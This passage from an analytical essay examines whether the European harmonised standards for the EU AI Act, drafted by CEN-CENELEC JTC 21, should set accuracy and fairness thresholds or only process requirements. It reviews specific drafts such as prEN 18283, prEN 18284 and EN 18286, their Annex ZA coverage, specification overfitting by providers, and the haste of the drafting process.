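The objection applies only to some standards. Gornet and Maxwell, who worked from the near-final text of the Act, accept that standards can define fairness measures, provide a common vocabulary and explain how to carry out a risk or impact assessment. They say a standard should not choose the definition of fairness for a given use, set an acceptable level of unfairness or fix the trade-off between fairness and performance. A standard could still prescribe sample sizes or require separate results for each group. Such rules would also stop providers from publishing only the measure that makes their system look best, which Gornet and Maxwell expect them to do.

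They go too far when they add that performance thresholds are nearly impossible to establish for AI because its behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the situation and the training data. An assessor can measure a system's error rate on a specified test set and compare it with a limit, even if individual errors are unpredictable. It is difficult to determine whether the test set resembles real use, but that is a technical question.

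Accuracy thresholds involve value judgements, but so do ordinary safety standards. A committee that decides how long a door must resist fire also decides how much safety is worth paying for. People accept this more easily because they agree that more resistance is better and argue mainly about the cost. The two fairness measures have no such agreed direction of improvement, because equalising one makes the other unequal. The case against letting engineers decide is therefore much stronger for the choice between fairness measures than for a maximum error rate.

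Gornet and Maxwell also object that a fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination. But a statistical gap is only evidence of discrimination. The perfect selector may be lawful despite its gap of 30 percentage points, and a system with no gap can still treat individuals unlawfully. A standard could require providers to investigate and justify any gap that exceeds the threshold. It would have to state that a gap below the threshold does not prove compliance.

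The presumption of conformity is also narrower than some of the criticism suggests. It covers the requirements of the AI Act but not equality law, so a rejected job applicant can still take the employer to court. The public may not be aware of this limit. Gornet and Maxwell point out that consumers often take the CE mark, which a provider puts on a conforming product, as a guarantee of quality, and that breast implants and glucose monitors with the mark have turned out to be seriously defective.

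### Whether disclosure would be enough

A standard that required only disclosure would not justify a presumption of conformity with all of Articles 10 and 15, which also require measures against harmful bias and an appropriate level of accuracy. If a recruitment system selected 90 per cent of the qualified applicants in group A and 40 per cent of those in group B, its provider could meet the standard by publishing both figures, without correcting the disparity. Such a standard could support a presumption for the duties to examine, document and inform, but its Annex ZA would have to list the other duties as not covered.

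The timing is also awkward because the provider declares conformity before it sells the system, while the local decision that Laux and colleagues want comes afterwards. An employer who reads the two figures can refuse to buy, but one who has already bought the system can do little about the model. The employer also has its own interests, and Laux and colleagues do not explain who would prevail if the employer and the rejected applicants disagreed about which measure should be equal. They criticise the second option because it could shift the blame to local users with little influence over the design, but disclosure would inform those users without giving them much more power.

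A standard could add a duty, like the one for miss rates, requiring the provider, before testing, to choose which measure to equalise and to justify a maximum gap. The Joint Research Centre researchers could probably accept such a clause if the choice was demonstrably appropriate. Laux and colleagues could not, because they think it is illegitimate for providers to set these limits without direct outside involvement. A more precise clause would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about who may choose.

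A public authority could make these value judgements for one use at a time by deciding, for example, which measure recruitment systems must equalise and how large a gap is tolerable. The standard would then only have to specify how to measure the gap, which engineers are well placed to do. But the final Act contains no such decision, and according to Laux and colleagues, equality law and the courts rarely provide thresholds that apply beyond a single case.

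## The case for process requirements, and what the published texts show

Since no public authority has set limits for each use, a general standard on accuracy or bias must either set them itself or tell providers how to set them. Defenders of process requirements favour the second option, arguing that AI systems vary, that few thresholds are agreed, and that a provider can easily tune a system to a fixed metric.

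### One standard for very different systems

Most of the JTC 21 drafts are horizontal standards, which apply to all kinds of AI systems in all sectors. Bisconti and Galisai argue in a February 2026 white paper that such a standard cannot set performance thresholds because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

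Even within one field, the same system can need different limits in different settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that an image classifier finds 90 per cent of diseased scans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones. In a screening programme where 2 per cent of scans show the disease, 27 per cent of the flagged scans are diseased. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of scans show it, 82 per cent of the flagged scans are diseased. A standard that required this share, known as precision, to be at least 50 per cent would reject the system for screening and accept it for the clinic, although its error rates are the same in both.

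Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. The horizontal standard specifies families of tests and the evidence a provider must keep, and a profile for each sector sets the limits. A profile for clinical triage could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease prevalence, while a rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

The proposed process requirements are demanding. A standard could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, adversarial testing by a team independent of the developers, and a test environment in which outsiders can rerun the evaluation. Many models give different outputs when run twice on the same input, so the white paper defines reproducibility as the stability of measured properties within declared bounds. Laboratories would report how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations.

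The weak point is that most of the sector profiles do not exist. Working Group 3's projects on computer vision and language processing cover types of technology, not uses such as recruitment. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists a proposed ISO/IEC document on bias in healthcare, but it is for health organisations that buy and use AI, not for providers. If the Commission cites a horizontal accuracy standard before a recruitment profile exists, providers of recruitment tools will get the presumption of conformity while using limits they chose themselves. Bisconti and Galisai expect assessors to look for evidence from both layers. By that logic, Annex ZA of a horizontal standard should claim only partial coverage of Article 15.

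### Why agreed thresholds are scarce

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, compares existing AI standards with those of older industries. The Commission's common specifications for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic tests set the number of experiments, who administers the test, the metrics and the thresholds. IEC 61508, an international functional safety standard, defines four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk of a failure and lists the measures for each.

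AI standards had nothing comparable, and Pouget and Zuhdi thought the gap would be hard to close. Engineers can break conventional software into simple components and check each one. They cannot do this with most machine learning systems, so they must rely on testing, which is a poor guide to how a system will behave in new situations. Pouget and Zuhdi say this is why many AI standards focus on governance and remain vague on technical specifications. For bias in particular, *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the European standards bodies, calls the state of the art in detection and mitigation "far from settled" and consensus among stakeholders doubtful.

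But the comparison also supports the critics. The Commission could set a threshold for HIV tests because they are one kind of product with one purpose, and it could probably do the same for melanoma detectors. The breadth of a horizontal standard is at least as large an obstacle to thresholds as the technology. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted standards for particular domains, and thought that precise technical specifications might be necessary to make conformity objectively verifiable.

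They also found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set them instead. It could decide, for example, that a consistent 20 per cent disparity in job evaluation scores between protected groups requires further investigation, and choose a much lower figure for access to medical services.

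### Providers that optimise for the metric

A fixed metric can also do harm if providers tune their systems to it. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) define specification overfitting as a system improving on a specified metric at the expense of its main task or of the broader requirement behind the metric. They read the AI Act as assuming that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to meet the metric will not harm its overall performance.

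The recruitment example, with its 70 interview places, shows how the second assumption can fail. The perfect selector left a gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups' selection rates. If a standard capped the gap at 10 points and set no other limit, the provider could comply by making the system worse at recognising qualified people. Selecting 54.5 per cent of qualified applicants and 24.5 per cent of unqualified ones in each group would shrink the gap to 9 points, but only about 38 of the 70 places would go to qualified applicants.

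Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 research papers that measured some additional property, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the metric, and in 48 they studied how this affected other metrics. In 59 they gave no advice on how developers should use the results. The survey covers research practice, so it does not show how often providers would game a legal standard.

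This is a good argument against relying on one metric, but a weaker one against performance criteria in general. The degraded system would fail a requirement to select a minimum share of qualified applicants. A process requirement also does not remove the temptation, because a provider that picks its own metric can pick one on which its system already does well.

### What the drafts contain

JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential until enquiry, and no text of the dataset draft, prEN 18284, is public. DIN sells an English version of the bias draft, prEN 18283, and publishes its scope. Free samples of the risk management and cybersecurity drafts, which come from other working groups, contain the table of contents, the scope and some definitions. The requirement clauses are in the versions for sale.

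| Draft | Wording of the scope | Type of requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18284, datasets | "metrics and methodology to assess dataset quality characteristics" | Method of measurement, with no limit mentioned |
| prEN 18283, bias | "concepts, measures and requirements" | Unclear |
| prEN 18228, risk management | "does not specify acceptable risk levels" | Process |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | "objective criteria" for judging security measures | Possibly performance |

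**Datasets.** The draft is to cover how to measure characteristics including representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody knows what these words mean in practice. But the scope mentions no limits, so the provider may still have to decide, for example, how much the ages in the training data may differ from those of the expected applicants.

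The most detailed public account of the dataset and bias drafts is a set of slides by the convenor of Working Group 3, Davenport (2025), titled *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It outlines the versions of 25 June 2025, nine weeks before the Commission's deadline. The dataset draft had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, including the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test items must not be near-copies of training items. The bias draft had a clause on measures of bias, next to which Davenport wrote "help welcomed".

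At the time, Working Group 3 was not standardising the conditions for using sensitive personal data to correct bias. Davenport explained that such use was conditionally permitted, not required, and that the committee lacked specific knowledge and prior work to draw on. He asked how one would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

**Bias.** The scope on DIN's site includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system). This wording fits poorly with Article 10, where the duty depends on the effect of a bias, not on whether the provider wants it. For example, a lender might deliberately specify a credit model that rewards unbroken employment. The model would do what the lender wanted, but it would tend to disadvantage women who have taken career breaks.

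The word "includes" leaves room for the standard to cover this case too, and the phrase that follows in the scope, "in the context of the AI Act", might do the same. But ETUC's February 2026 summary describes the draft more narrowly, as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. If the final requirements are that narrow, Annex ZA will have to list intended bias as not covered.

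The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), has an annex stating that the dataset standard covers the duties to examine and correct bias through binding references to the bias standard. Under M/613, however, such references do not count as legal coverage, so either the dataset standard must contain its own bias requirements or the bias standard needs an Annex ZA for those duties.

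The scope of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. About four pages of the draft cover how to set these criteria, and an informative annex covers interference with fundamental rights. The scope also excludes risks to organisations, which meets the Joint Research Centre's objection that international standards protect the wrong interests.

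The sentence about risk levels closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The Commission has cited the European version of that standard under the medical device rules, which gives defenders of process requirements a precedent. But a device manufacturer must also supply clinical evidence and usually satisfy a notified body. The provider of a recruitment tool has to do neither, so much more depends on the limits it sets for itself.

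The draft cybersecurity standard supports Article 15(5) and shows the most signs of containing performance criteria. Its table of contents, published by iTeh Standards, lists tests for resistance to poisoned data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, followed by a clause called "Acceptance criteria". That clause takes up only part of page 39, where two other testing clauses and the chapter on documentation also start. This is hardly enough room for separate limits for each kind of attack, so the clause probably requires the provider to set limits and justify them. The introduction also allows a provider to replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with other measures, if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

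### The standard that the Commission has accepted

Working Group 2 of JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard cited in October 2026, separately from ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 but not to use it for the presumption of conformity. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the law and leaves out customers' expectations, which the general standard ISO 9001 includes.

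The Greek standards body has put the enquiry draft of October 2025 online. The final text may differ from it, and the scope changed before the formal vote to focus on providers of high-risk systems. In the draft, Annex ZA matches clauses to these provisions of the Act:

- Article 17(1), which requires a quality management system;
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation;
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after its sale.

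The annex marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality system to the provider's size, as "Not covered". It lists the risk management element of Article 17 as covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. It does not mention Articles 10 and 15. The annex is a useful model for the engineering standards because it states where coverage stops.

The clauses on testing are process requirements. Providers must define test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but CEN-CENELEC does not supply the limits. The draft does contain some numerical performance criteria for the provider's conduct, which the legislature had already set in the Act. For example, a provider must report a serious incident within ten days if it involves a death and within two days if it involves critical infrastructure.

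The citation shows that the Commission will accept a standard in which providers set their own test limits, at least for Article 17. That is weak evidence about the engineering drafts. Article 17 requires procedures, so a standard that specifies procedures can cover it fully, but Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a provider can fail to reach even by following a careful procedure.

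### Whether speed has lowered quality

CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. ETUC reported that a delivery calendar presented that autumn also set strict time limits on resolving comments. The danger is that national standards bodies approve a draft with comments and never vote on the later changes.

EN 18286 went through both an enquiry vote and a formal vote. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the draft failed. It fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote, and it drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a resolution for the comments, and JTC 21 scheduled five days in London in early March to discuss the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards.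 That was about three months after the London meeting, so skipping the formal vote would have saved roughly three months at most.

The drafts show some signs of haste. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 labels the conformity assessment framework prEN 18284, which is the number of the dataset standard. The risk management draft of May 2026 makes a binding reference to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although JTC 21 had already moved transparency and human oversight to another part. Such slips are easy to correct and prove little about the substance, but the second shows how hard it is for national bodies to judge a draft when the documents it depends on are still changing.

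Working Group 3 has had more time than the original deadlines suggest. Its experts reviewed the dataset and bias drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. If the bias draft passes its enquiry, JTC 21 can publish it without a formal vote, and the Commission's assessment will be the main remaining check.

Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine each Annex ZA, but none of their reports on Working Group 3 drafts has been published. In February 2025 JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional versions of six standards. The Commission returned preliminary assessments of five of them, including the dataset draft but not the bias draft, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The assessments went to the working groups and have not been published either.

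The European Ombudsman later asked the Commission whether it had done interim reviews and would replace deficient standards with common specifications. The Commission replied in February 2026 and let the Ombudsman inspect documents, which clarified "several key aspects" of its role, according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

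The joint draft on accuracy and robustness was nearly finished before JTC 21 replaced it with two new projects in August 2026. Working Group 4 had dealt with the last disputed comments in January and planned to send the final version to the Commission around the end of February. It is not publicly known whether the Commission's assessment led to the restart.
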